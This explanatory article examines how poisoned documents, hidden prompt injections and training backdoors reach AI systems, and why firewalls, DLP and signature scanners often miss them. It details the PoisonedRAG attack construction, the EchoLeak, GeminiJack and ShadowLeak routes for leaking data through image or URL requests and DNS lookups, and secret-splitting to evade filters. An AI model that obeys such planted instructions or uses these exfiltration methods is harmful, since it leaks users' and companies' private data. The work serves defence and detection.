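# Why traditional security monitoring misses poisoned content in ingested data, and how such content can be detected

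## How poisoned content enters an AI system

AI systems built on large language models work largely with text that their operators did not write. Search assistants read web pages, office assistants read email and shared files, and developers train the models on text from the internet. A system's ingestion pipeline is the series of automated steps by which it fetches, parses, stores and later uses outside content. Poisoned content is material that an attacker plants to make an AI system that reads or learns from it behave as the attacker wants, for instance by repeating a false claim or carrying out an instruction that its user never gave.

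An attacker can plant poisoned content without malware or a break-in. The attacker edits a public page, posts an article or sends a document, and the pipeline collects the text as designed. Organisations have traditionally watched for attacks with three kinds of monitor. Network monitoring records which machines connect to which, and how much data moves between them. Signature scanning compares new material with patterns from known attacks, such as a telltale phrase or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Behavioural baselining scores new activity against a statistical model of normal activity. None of these tools checks whether a sentence is true. Content-level detection, a newer family of methods, examines what the material says, where it came from or what it does to a model.

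### A supplier's document

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from the files on a shared drive and can send email on a user's behalf. Suppliers can upload files to one folder on that drive, and one supplier uploads a twelve-page document of delivery terms.

In version A, a paragraph on page nine falsely states that the manufacturer pays this supplier's invoices without the usual second approval. In version B, the delivery terms are accurate, but the file also contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to send data from the drive to an outside address. Either way, the manufacturer receives an ordinary file in the right folder from a known account.

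### From the drive to the model

The pipeline starts with a connector, a small program that checks the drive at intervals and fetches anything new. A parser then turns the file into plain text. In version B, this usually removes the formatting that hides a sentence from human readers, so the sentence looks like all the others. Next, the system splits the text into passages called chunks, because twelve pages cover too many topics to match any one question well and would take up too much of the model's input.

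An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system stores the passages and their embeddings in an index. The collection of documents it searches using this index is its knowledge base.

Nothing more happens until somebody asks a question, which may be months later. Suppose an accounts clerk asks whether this supplier's invoices need a second approval. The system embeds the question too, and compares it with the stored passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, define the step in terms that amount to this:

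retrieved set = the k passages d with the largest sim(E(q), E(d))

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model, and sim is a similarity function, commonly the dot product of the two lists of numbers or their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both lists to length one). Many production systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Finally, the system puts the selected passages into the model's input, along with the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the model writes an answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

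Retrieval and reranking select passages for relevance. In the basic design, no step checks whether a passage is true or who stood to gain by writing it. The last step adds another weakness because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says this underlies many of the security problems of language-model applications. It compares the weakness with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In version B, the supplier's hidden sentence and the manufacturer's instructions reach the model as one continuous text.

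Mixing also makes it harder for the model to tell where one document ends and the next begins. *False RAG Entry Injection*, an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes text inside a single file that the model mistakes for a separate retrieved document. According to MITRE, this technique bypasses data monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly, because the index contains no such document. The entry gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often the technique works.

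### Four routes in

The shared drive is one of four routes by which poisoned content can enter an AI system. NIST distinguishes attackers who control part of a model's training data from attackers who control resources, such as documents and web pages, that a system takes in while it runs. The second group can be divided further by where the text goes.

Poisoned content can first enter an AI system through its training data. Developers collect this data from so many sources that an attacker can insert examples into one of them. Whatever the model learns from those examples stays in its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) even after the developer deletes the text.

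In the invented case, the poisoned content enters through the knowledge base of a RAG system. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* defines the attack as getting malicious content into the data that such a system indexes, which may only require placing a document where the indexer will find it. Intruders with access to the database could write to it directly, but MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* lists abuse of the normal ingestion mechanism as an alternative, and a separate document or email is enough to carry the text. With this route, a defender can at least inspect the passage, because it is in the index before anyone asks about it, and the operator can remove it.

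Poisoned content leaves less evidence when an AI system reads it live. In an agent, a model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a browser or a mail client and reading what they return. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker places where those tools will pick it up. The agent may open a page once, act on it and keep no copy, and the page's owner can change the text soon afterwards. Unless the operator logs what the tools returned, an investigator may have no record of what the agent read.

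The fourth route is long-term memory, the notes an agent saves for later sessions. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document an agent retrieves in one session can alter its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly in either session.

One file can enter by several of these routes. The manufacturer's assistant might index the supplier's document, open the file itself when a user asks for a summary, and save a note about payment terms. Deleting the file from the drive would not remove the note.

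### Three kinds of poison

What a planted text contains matters to a defender as much as how it arrived, because different contents leave different traces.

A false fact, as in version A, contains no command or odd characters, and a language model can write it in fluent prose. The signs of poisoning appear when the statement is compared with other information. It contradicts genuine documents if any cover the same point, it may resemble the question it targets suspiciously closely, and it may come from a source with no authority to state it. If the attack works, the visible result is a wrong answer that a person then acts on. In the invented case, a clerk pays an invoice, and every system involved records normal activity.

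A hidden instruction, as in version B, is an indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction placed in content that a model reads while working for someone else. It has to contain a request addressed to the model, which gives a text classifier more signs to detect. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for retrieved passages that targets only false facts, and treats injection as a related but distinct attack. A successful injection also tends to cause an action, such as an email to an unfamiliar address, that other monitors may record.

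The third kind consists of training examples that implant a trigger. The attacker pairs a word or phrase with a chosen behaviour, and the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Each example can look harmless alone, and the evidence lies in a pattern across many examples and, after training, in the model's weights. A reviewer who reads documents one by one may well approve them all.

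These categories can overlap. Tran and colleagues describe planted knowledge-base documents that the retriever returns only when a question contains a trigger phrase. This gives a false fact some of the concealment of a backdoor trained into a model, but the attacker needs no access to training. A single file can also contain both a false rule and an instruction.

### Why the planted document gets retrieved

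A bad document can affect a model's answers even when the knowledge base holds millions of passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the standard demonstration of this in *PoisonedRAG*. They reasoned that a planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever has to rank it among the top k for the target question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after receiving the text. These conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question would rank very high but would not steer the model toward the attacker's answer.

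The attacker builds each poisoned text from two parts. The first part matches the question. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever's internals, this part is a copy of the question, because no other text resembles it more closely. The second part is a passage of about thirty words that steers the system's answer by presenting the false answer as fact.

Tests of each part alone show why the pair works. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, the retriever returned bare copies of the question every time, but the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the attacker's answer) was only 3%. The steering passages alone reached 69%, because the retriever missed about half of them. Together the two parts reached 97%. On another question set, HotpotQA, the steering passages alone succeeded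 every time, so the copied question helps but isn't always necessary. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, later removed the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages and found that 93% of them were still retrieved for their target question, which is a problem for any detector that relies on spotting the copy.

The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box version succeeded on 97% of target questions in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. The size of the collection offers little protection because a planted text has to outrank only the passages close to the same question, and there may be very few of those. However, the set-up helped the attacker considerably, because the system retrieved five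 passages and the attacker planted five, so in most cases the model received almost nothing else.

### What later benchmarks found

Later teams re-ran the same attack on other models and on more realistic pipelines, and mostly got lower figures. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and then added more correct passages to the collection. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker. Bin Munir and colleagues ran the attack without defenses to get a baseline for their filter. All the results below are for the black-box attack on Natural Questions.

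| Test | Answering model | Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | original set-up | 97% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | re-run, no defence | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | re-run, no defence | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | more correct passages | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | many more correct passages | 3% |
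| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | no reranker | 72.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | with either of two rerankers | 34.8%, 31.6% |

The largest drop came from adding true text. In the original collection, the retriever returned only one correct passage among the top five for most questions, which left room for the planted ones. Correct passages also helped after retrieval. In the first expanded collection, the retriever still returned much of the poison, but only 11% of attacks succeeded. Adding true text may protect the invented manufacturer less, because a payment rule for one supplier may appear in only one genuine document or none, which is close to the sparse condition in which the attack does well.

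Yang and colleagues found that reranking worked better against some kinds of poison than others. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4% or 4.6%, depending on the reranker, while the rate for false passages without a copied question fell only from 37.0% to 27.6% or 30.2%. Part of the gain came from appending the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, which cancelled the advantage of poison that already contained it.

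Splitting documents into chunks can also weaken poison. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, at the smallest chunk size they tested, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept about 32% of the whole document's similarity score. A text short enough to fit inside one chunk would escape this effect, and the original steering passages were short. Both Nie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues later built poison that survived these steps much better, so ordinary pipeline design makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

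Newer models are also vulnerable to poisoned content. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on 15 poisoning scenarios each and recorded attack success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. Those rates represent only 7 and 14 successful attacks, so the ranking of the models is only weakly supported.

Some of the spread comes from how success is scored. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the answer contained the attacker's target string, and their manual check gave similar totals. That agreement may not hold when the model reads poison and genuine text side by side, because an answer can mention a false claim in order to question it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question and found the target string in 60 of 100 answers. A second model, used as a judge, classified only 35 of the 100 as endorsing it and another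 9 as uncertain. For a sparse collection without a reranker, a defender might reasonably assume that roughly a third to three quarters of well-targeted attempts succeed, which is ample reason to look for the poison before the model reads it.

### How many alarms are real

Any detector for poisoned content will flag some harmless items and miss some poisoned ones. Three quantities determine how likely a flagged item is to be poisoned. The detection rate r is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, so the false negative rate is 1 − r. The false positive rate f is the share of harmless items that it flags. The third quantity, p, is the share of all items that are poisoned, which depends on the collection and not on the detector.

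Out of N items, pN are poisoned and the detector flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)fN of those. Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact poisoned, is therefore

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the manufacturer's drive holds 100,000 documents, of which 10 are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 1,000 harmless documents along with 9 or 10 poisoned ones, so its precision will be just under 1%. A perfect detection rate would barely change that, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%.

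The value of p also depends on where the detector runs. It is tiny across a whole knowledge base but can approach 1 among the five passages retrieved for a question under attack. However, the detector must also process every ordinary question, where p is zero. A published detection rate therefore means little without a false positive rate measured at the same threshold. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false positive rate for the setting in which the defence would run.

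## What network monitoring sees when poisoned content arrives

Network monitoring tools rarely detect a poisoned document when it arrives. If the document later causes an AI system to send data out, the same tools have another chance to detect the attack by inspecting the outgoing request. Strict limits on where the system can send data can stop the theft even if nobody has noticed the poisoned document.

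### What the tools record and when they raise an alert

A firewall reads the header of each packet that crosses a network boundary. The header gives the source and destination addresses, the protocol and the port number, which roughly indicates the service (443 for encrypted web traffic, for example). The firewall permits or blocks the connection according to a list of rules, and its log usually shows the endpoints, the time and the number of bytes. A connection that breaks a rule triggers an alert, as does traffic above a volume set by an administrator.

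Intrusion detection systems examine more of the traffic. Two of the best-known, Snort and Suricata, compare it with signatures of known attacks, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). A sample Suricata rule in *GRIDAI* (2025), a paper on generating such rules automatically, raises an alert when the address in a web request contains a particular string of characters. Zeek, which often runs alongside these tools, mainly keeps detailed logs of connections for analysts to search.

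A network monitor can log a lot of malicious activity without raising an alert. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports a test of Zeek, with its default settings, on recorded traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Every alert correctly identified the infected machine, but much of the malicious activity appeared only in the logs. Those logs would still help an investigator who already knew what to look for.

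Web filters, also known as secure web gateways, handle requests from employees' browsers. They check each domain against lists of forbidden categories and known malicious sites, and they can link a request to a user. Cloudflare, which sells such a gateway, describes reports that show which AI applications a company's employees use. These reports help a company find an unapproved chatbot, but they show nothing about the documents an approved one reads.

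Encryption hides the contents of most web traffic from all these tools. An organisation can route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again, provided its computers trust the proxy's certificate. Without decryption, a monitor still gets the addresses, timing and volume, and usually the domain name of the server.

Data loss prevention, or DLP, searches outgoing material for information that should not leave. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a current version, built into a gateway between a company's applications and outside AI vendors. It combines fixed patterns with a trained model that uses context, because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Each application has its own policy for handling matches. The paper presents this as a way to reduce exposure, with accuracy that varies by type of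 data, and does not promise to catch every sensitive value.

### The supplier's document on the network

In the invented case, the supplier uploads the file over an encrypted connection. If a cloud provider hosts the shared drive, the file goes straight there, and the manufacturer's firewall has no record of it. The connector then fetches the file like any other new file. Versions A and B differ from a harmless document by a sentence or a paragraph, so the network records of their arrival look practically the same as those for a harmless document.

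Version A causes no suspicious traffic later either. If an outside vendor runs the model that answers the accounts clerk's question, a DLP gateway may scan the outgoing false payment rule in plain text. But the gateway checks for sensitive data, so a match would show only that the company was sending out a confidential rule, not that the rule was false. The clerk then pays the invoice over the usual connection to the bank. Changing the threshold would not help, because a true document would have produced the same traffic.

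In version B, the assistant's only outbound request is an email that sends data from the drive to an outside address. The firewall's log shows a connection to the company's usual mail service, as it does for every other email. The mail system has access to the recipient's address and the attachment, so a DLP rule on outgoing mail could raise an alert if the attachment contained bank details, or if company policy barred messages to unknown recipients. If the assistant could also open web pages, the instruction might have it send the data in a web request instead, and a web filter would then record an unfamiliar domain.

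Some injected instructions cause harm without any network traffic. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents on 202 pairings of an ordinary task with a malicious "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. The monitor exposed the injections effectively overall, but in one case a script only added an attacker's address to a code project's settings as a place the agent could later send code. The agent never sent any code, the change stayed inside its permitted workspace, and none of the monitor's four classes of rule matched.

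### Three attacks on commercial assistants

In 2025, security companies disclosed three version B attacks on widely used products. All three hid the stolen data in a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request sends the full address to the server, which commonly logs it, so any private text in the address reaches whoever runs the server. A browser also sends a request when it loads an image, which requires no click.

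EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), researchers at the security company Aim demonstrated it with a plain email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and put sensitive text into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser then requested the image.

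Microsoft had three controls along this path. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like a request to its human recipient. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. A content security policy, which lists the domains from which a web page may load material, blocked the attacker's domain but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the data left through that service. A customer's web filter could therefore detect only a connection to Microsoft, which a company that runs on Microsoft 365 cannot practically block.

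Aim Security gave conflicting accounts of what customers could have done. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the company's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, Aim's Q&A page, says that organisations could use DLP labels or configure Copilot to ignore external email. Ignoring external email would have kept the planted message away from the model, but customers would have lost a useful feature.

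According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it and said no customers were affected.

GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data. The security company Noma reported it to Google in May or June 2025 (accounts differ) and disclosed it in December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the attacker planted instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee's routine search retrieved the planted item, Gemini searched the company's data for terms the attacker had chosen and put the results in the address of an image in its answer. Noma's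 research lead told TechNadu, in *New AI-Native Threat*, that the team had extracted lengthy emails this way.

The browser sent this request to the attacker's server without passing through a trusted service. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that the content looked clean to email scanners, the query looked like a standard AI query to DLP tools, and the image request was indistinguishable from normal browser traffic. The last claim is probably too strong. A web filter would have logged a domain that the company might never have contacted before, and a DLP tool that decrypts traffic could have inspected the email text in the web address. It is unknown whether typical settings would have triggered an alert in either case.

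SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Google confirmed Noma's findings. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes a proof of concept and reports that the two companies had resolved the flaw by November. Neither article reports any exploitation. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the flaw as having "directly led to harm", but it seems to treat the researchers' demonstration as an actual theft.

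ShadowLeak left the customer with the least to observe. The security company Radware demonstrated this attack in *ShadowLeak* (2025) on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can read a connected mailbox. The attacker sends an email containing instructions that a human reader can't see. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent opens an address on the attacker's server and includes personal details from other emails. A simple instruction worked about half the time, and a more persuasive one worked considerably more often.

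The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data never crossed the customer's network, and a firewall, web filter or DLP system at the customer's boundary had nothing to record. Radware told the news site The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, which OpenAI fixed by early August 2025 (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Radware's statement is less reassuring than it would be for the other two attacks, because a victim would have had no network records to check.

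The table sets out what each control had to work with, inferred from the routes that the researchers describe.

| Control | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or file scanner | Plain email without malware | Ordinary document, email or invitation | Email with text hidden by formatting |
| Customer's firewall | Encrypted connection to Microsoft | Encrypted connection to an outside server | Nothing |
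| Customer's web filter | Permitted Microsoft domain | Attacker's domain | Nothing |
| Customer's DLP, with decryption | Stolen text inside an address at Microsoft | Stolen text inside an address at the attacker's domain | Nothing |
| Provider's own network | Request from a Teams service to an outside server | Gemini's searches, but not the image request | Request from the agent to an outside server |

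### Who makes the claims of blindness

Many claims that standard tools cannot detect these attacks come from companies that sell an alternative. Radware (2025), in the press release that announced ShadowLeak, wrote that the attack leaves "no network level evidence". That is accurate at the customer's boundary, but the request crossed OpenAI's network, where OpenAI could have logged or blocked it. Noma told Infosecurity Magazine that existing tools "weren't designed to detect when your AI assistant becomes an exfiltration engine", which describes their purpose, not what they record. TechNadu's article on GeminiJack reports that the theft would look like normal traffic to traditional tools, but it also recommends limiting outbound destinations, a long-established network control.

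Barlow (2026) makes a more careful version of the claim in *RAG and ruin*, written for Intigriti, a company that runs paid bug-hunting programmes. Barlow argues that firewalls are unlikely to catch poisoned documents reliably, because they check traffic, signatures and addresses, not whether a legitimate-looking document will mislead a model. This fits how firewalls work, but it covers only the arrival of poisoned documents, not what firewalls might catch when data leaves.

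No one appears to have run a controlled test that sends poisoned documents through standard firewalls, intrusion detection systems and DLP products and counts the alerts. A useful test would send matched clean and poisoned files through the same pipeline, under default and tuned settings, and report both missed attacks and false alarms. For now, the claim that these tools miss poisoned content is based on how they are designed and on accounts of individual attacks.

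### Limiting where data can go

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though it used the researchers' own filters rather than commercial products. They built an agent around a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, put sensitive data in its context and asked it to summarise web pages containing hidden instructions. In 480 runs, the agent sent a request to the attacker's server 88% of the time. In 95% of those cases, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a monitor that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all the thefts.

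Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, the agent leaked data every time. A standing instruction to ignore commands in web content cut this to two thirds of runs, and labelling the web content as untrusted made no difference. With a list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to send data in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The result is still useful because it shows that, unlike the other defences, a destination limit works however thoroughly the planted text has misled the model.

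The results for DLP are harder to interpret. One filter blocked addresses that contained words such as "password", another blocked random-looking strings, and no data escaped in either condition. But the agent attempted a leak in only 23% of runs with the word filter, and in none with the random-string filter. A filter that checks a finished request should not change how often a model attempts one. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking strings under monitoring, which would require the model to have information about the monitor.

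Lan and colleagues also had the agent split a secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The extra steps also made the attack less reliable, with the agent contacting the attacker's server in about 77% of runs instead of 99%. Splitting should weaken any DLP rule that looks for a complete secret, though the comparison of defences tested only unsplit data. Splitting does not help the attacker get past a list of permitted destinations.

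Other researchers recommend similar limits. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) argues for blocking all outbound connections by default, including those to a company's internal systems, and allowing only the destinations an agent needs. It gives network controls a smaller role against attacks that stay within an application, such as a harmful database query. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied models that an attacker had trained to leak data through relevant-looking web requests. It recommends adding limits for each tool on how much data it sends and how random the contents of an address look.

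Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, explains why this works. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out (Willison, 2026). Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The outbound route is often the easiest to restrict, because the manufacturer would have little use for an assistant that couldn't read company files or outside documents.

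A destination list also has gaps. The manufacturer's assistant has to write to suppliers, so the list would include their addresses, and in version B the thief may be the supplier. EchoLeak went through a permitted service that fetched other addresses. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination. Name lookups, the queries that turn a domain name into a numerical address, can also carry data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. That environment could not connect directly to the internet, but name lookups still worked and carried the contents of conversations to an outside server. OpenAI completed a fix on February 20, 2026.

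Only the provider can enforce such limits on agents that run on its servers. OpenAI's method checks the whole address instead of only the domain. Its agents may open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it in public. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that contains a user's private data. If it hasn't found an address, the system tries a different site or asks the user. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the independent security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, notes that an agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice of which public pages to open.

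OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, described in *Lockdown Mode*, that restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off Deep Research and agent mode. The company doesn't guarantee that this prevents every theft, and it warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still lead to an incorrect answer. The setting wouldn't affect Version A, because that version needs no outbound request.

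These controls help only firms that have them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that most small and medium-sized firms have no formal DLP and would typically not notice an encrypted upload to an unknown server. This is a modelling assumption, not a survey result, but if it is right, many firms would miss even the visible request in an attack like GeminiJack.

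Network controls are more useful against an intruder who bypasses normal ingestion and writes directly to a knowledge base's index. Only a few machines, such as the one that runs the indexing service, should need to do that. A firewall rule can block all other machines and log their attempts to connect, and an attempt from an employee's laptop would have few innocent explanations. The rule doesn't stop the supplier's document, because the authorised indexing service writes it to the index.

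## Why signatures work poorly on natural language

A network monitor records little about the supplier's document beyond an address and a byte count. A malware scanner examines the file's contents, but it seldom helps because it looks for features that malicious software almost always has and that a poisoned sentence doesn't need.

### How scanners recognise malware

Hash matching is the simplest check. The scanner runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256 and looks up the resulting fingerprint in a list of fingerprints of known malicious files. Two different files practically never share a fingerprint, so a match is almost conclusive. However, changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, so the method works only while the attacker keeps sending the same file. Malware authors often do, because they may send one build of a program to thousands of victims.

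Pattern rules tolerate some change. YARA, a widely used tool for writing them, lets an analyst list pieces of text or byte sequences, with wildcards where variants differ, and set a condition such as "at least three of these five, in a file under two megabytes". The scanner raises an alert if a file meets the condition. This works because a new version of a malicious program usually keeps much of the old code, and a good rule targets a part that would be laborious to rewrite.

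A web application firewall screens requests sent to a website. It first decodes each request, so that an attacker can't hide characters by writing them in another notation. It then compares the contents with patterns for known types of attack. Many of these firewalls add points for each matching rule and block the request if the total passes a threshold. Pattern matching relies on exploits having a recognisable form. For example, to make a database run a command typed into a search box, an attacker has to include symbols and keywords from the database's query language, which ordinary customers rarely type.

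A sandbox opens the file in an isolated virtual machine and records which programs start, which files change and which servers the machine contacts. If a supposed invoice launches a command shell and begins encrypting the disk, the sandbox classifies it as malicious. Rewriting the code doesn't help the attacker much, because the program still has to carry out the harmful action. The method fails when a file does nothing during the test.

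Poisoned text need not have any of these properties. Moving a comma changes the text's hash, so it no longer matches a known signature. A language model can easily reword a paragraph a hundred times, and the versions share no code that a pattern rule could match. An instruction to a model also needs no special symbols. A model accepts a request in many phrasings and languages, whereas a database rejects a command with a misspelt keyword. The email in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant read like a request to a colleague.

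A sandbox also has no malicious behavior to observe. The false payment rule in version A is not executable and does harm when a clerk believes it. The instruction in version B takes effect only when a model with access to tools reads it, and an ordinary sandbox has a word processor but no such model.

### Signatures for language

A defender can still write rules for suspicious phrases. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes one such scanner. It first normalises the text by replacing digits used as letters and look-alike letters from other alphabets, and decodes common encodings such as Base64. It then checks the text against 93 regular expressions, patterns that allow for some variation in wording. Their targets include attempts to override instructions, extract hidden prompts, misuse tools and send data out. Another 50 terms contribute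 to a score, and words typical of legitimate work, such as "debug" and "explain", suppress weak signals.

Other rule sets are cruder. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, includes one that flags a text if any single pattern matches, but only as a lower bound for comparison.

The rules also have to run on the text that contains the attack. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the first layer applies phrase patterns and a trained classifier to the user's question. It never receives the retrieved documents, so it offers no protection against version B, and the design needs a second layer to screen those documents.

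*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes rules as fast and precise on known wording but easy to bypass with a paraphrase or a synonym. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested a set of 75 hand-written patterns. It had a precision of 99.2%, so nearly everything it flagged was an attack, but it found only 14.1% of the attacks.

Corll says that these figures come from a test set with 248 attacks, which can't be quite right. Detecting 14.1% of those attacks would mean catching 35, and a single false alarm would then lower precision to 97.2%. The figures may come from a larger set that Corll used earlier. They also describe one developer's rules, tested on attacks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Rules written mainly for English would miss most attacks in the other three languages. But about three quarters of the attacks in Corll's training data were in English, so if the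 test set had a similar mix, language alone would not explain such a low detection rate.

### Google's search of the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl. Each monthly snapshot of this public archive contains 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums.

The search had three stages. Software first selected pages containing well-known signatures, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. The last two stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Research papers, teaching material and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a rule that matches phrases can't distinguish these quotations from attacks.

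Google gave no totals, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) did for a similar search in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They considered trained classifiers too resource-intensive at this scale and used an algorithm that looks for every phrase in a single pass through the text. The search matched 20,350 pages, and a largely manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, just under half.

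The other 10,674 pages were false alarms, about nine per million addresses searched. They made up more than half of the flagged pages because real injections were about as rare, even though a false positive rate of 0.0009% would look excellent in a benchmark.

The next table compares Google's categories with the closest counts from Khodayari and colleagues, who also used two search engines for internet-connected servers and confirmed 15,387 injections in all. Some examples come from SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, and one text can count towards several purposes.

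| Purpose | Example from Google's search | Count by Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prank or disruption | Talk like a bird | 8,469 demands for junk output |
| Helpful guidance | Add context to a summary | No equivalent category |
| Promotion | Call one company the best | 1,521 |
| Keeping AI agents away | Do not crawl this site | 4,093 restrictions on using content |
| Identifying AI agents | No equivalent category | 3,096 |
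| Data theft | Email credentials to an address | 13 |
| Destruction | Delete the user's files | 157 harmful commands |

Google found that the malicious cases were not very sophisticated. One attempt at data theft was a website author's experiment, and Google thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to succeed. It did not find a significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Some texts meant to deter AI agents were more inventive, including one written to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

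The method probably accounts for some of this, because a search for well-known phrases is likely to miss attackers who chose their wording more carefully. Google acknowledges that its search might miss uncommon signatures.

Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without totals, the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each snapshot also covers somewhat different pages. The increase is a reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't show how common they are.

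The search didn't cover much of the material that AI systems read. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google describes the archive as covering the English-speaking web. It doesn't contain private email or shared drives, so the search couldn't have found a case like the supplier's document. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website can also serve poisoned text only to particular AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a clean page. Their own search covered only text, so it would have missed instructions inside images.

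Neither search could find false facts, because a page with an invented statistic contains no phrase that distinguishes it from a page with a real one.

### Reused templates and known campaigns

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that detection has to go beyond simple pattern matching. Evidence from the web supports this but also shows that pattern matching is still useful.

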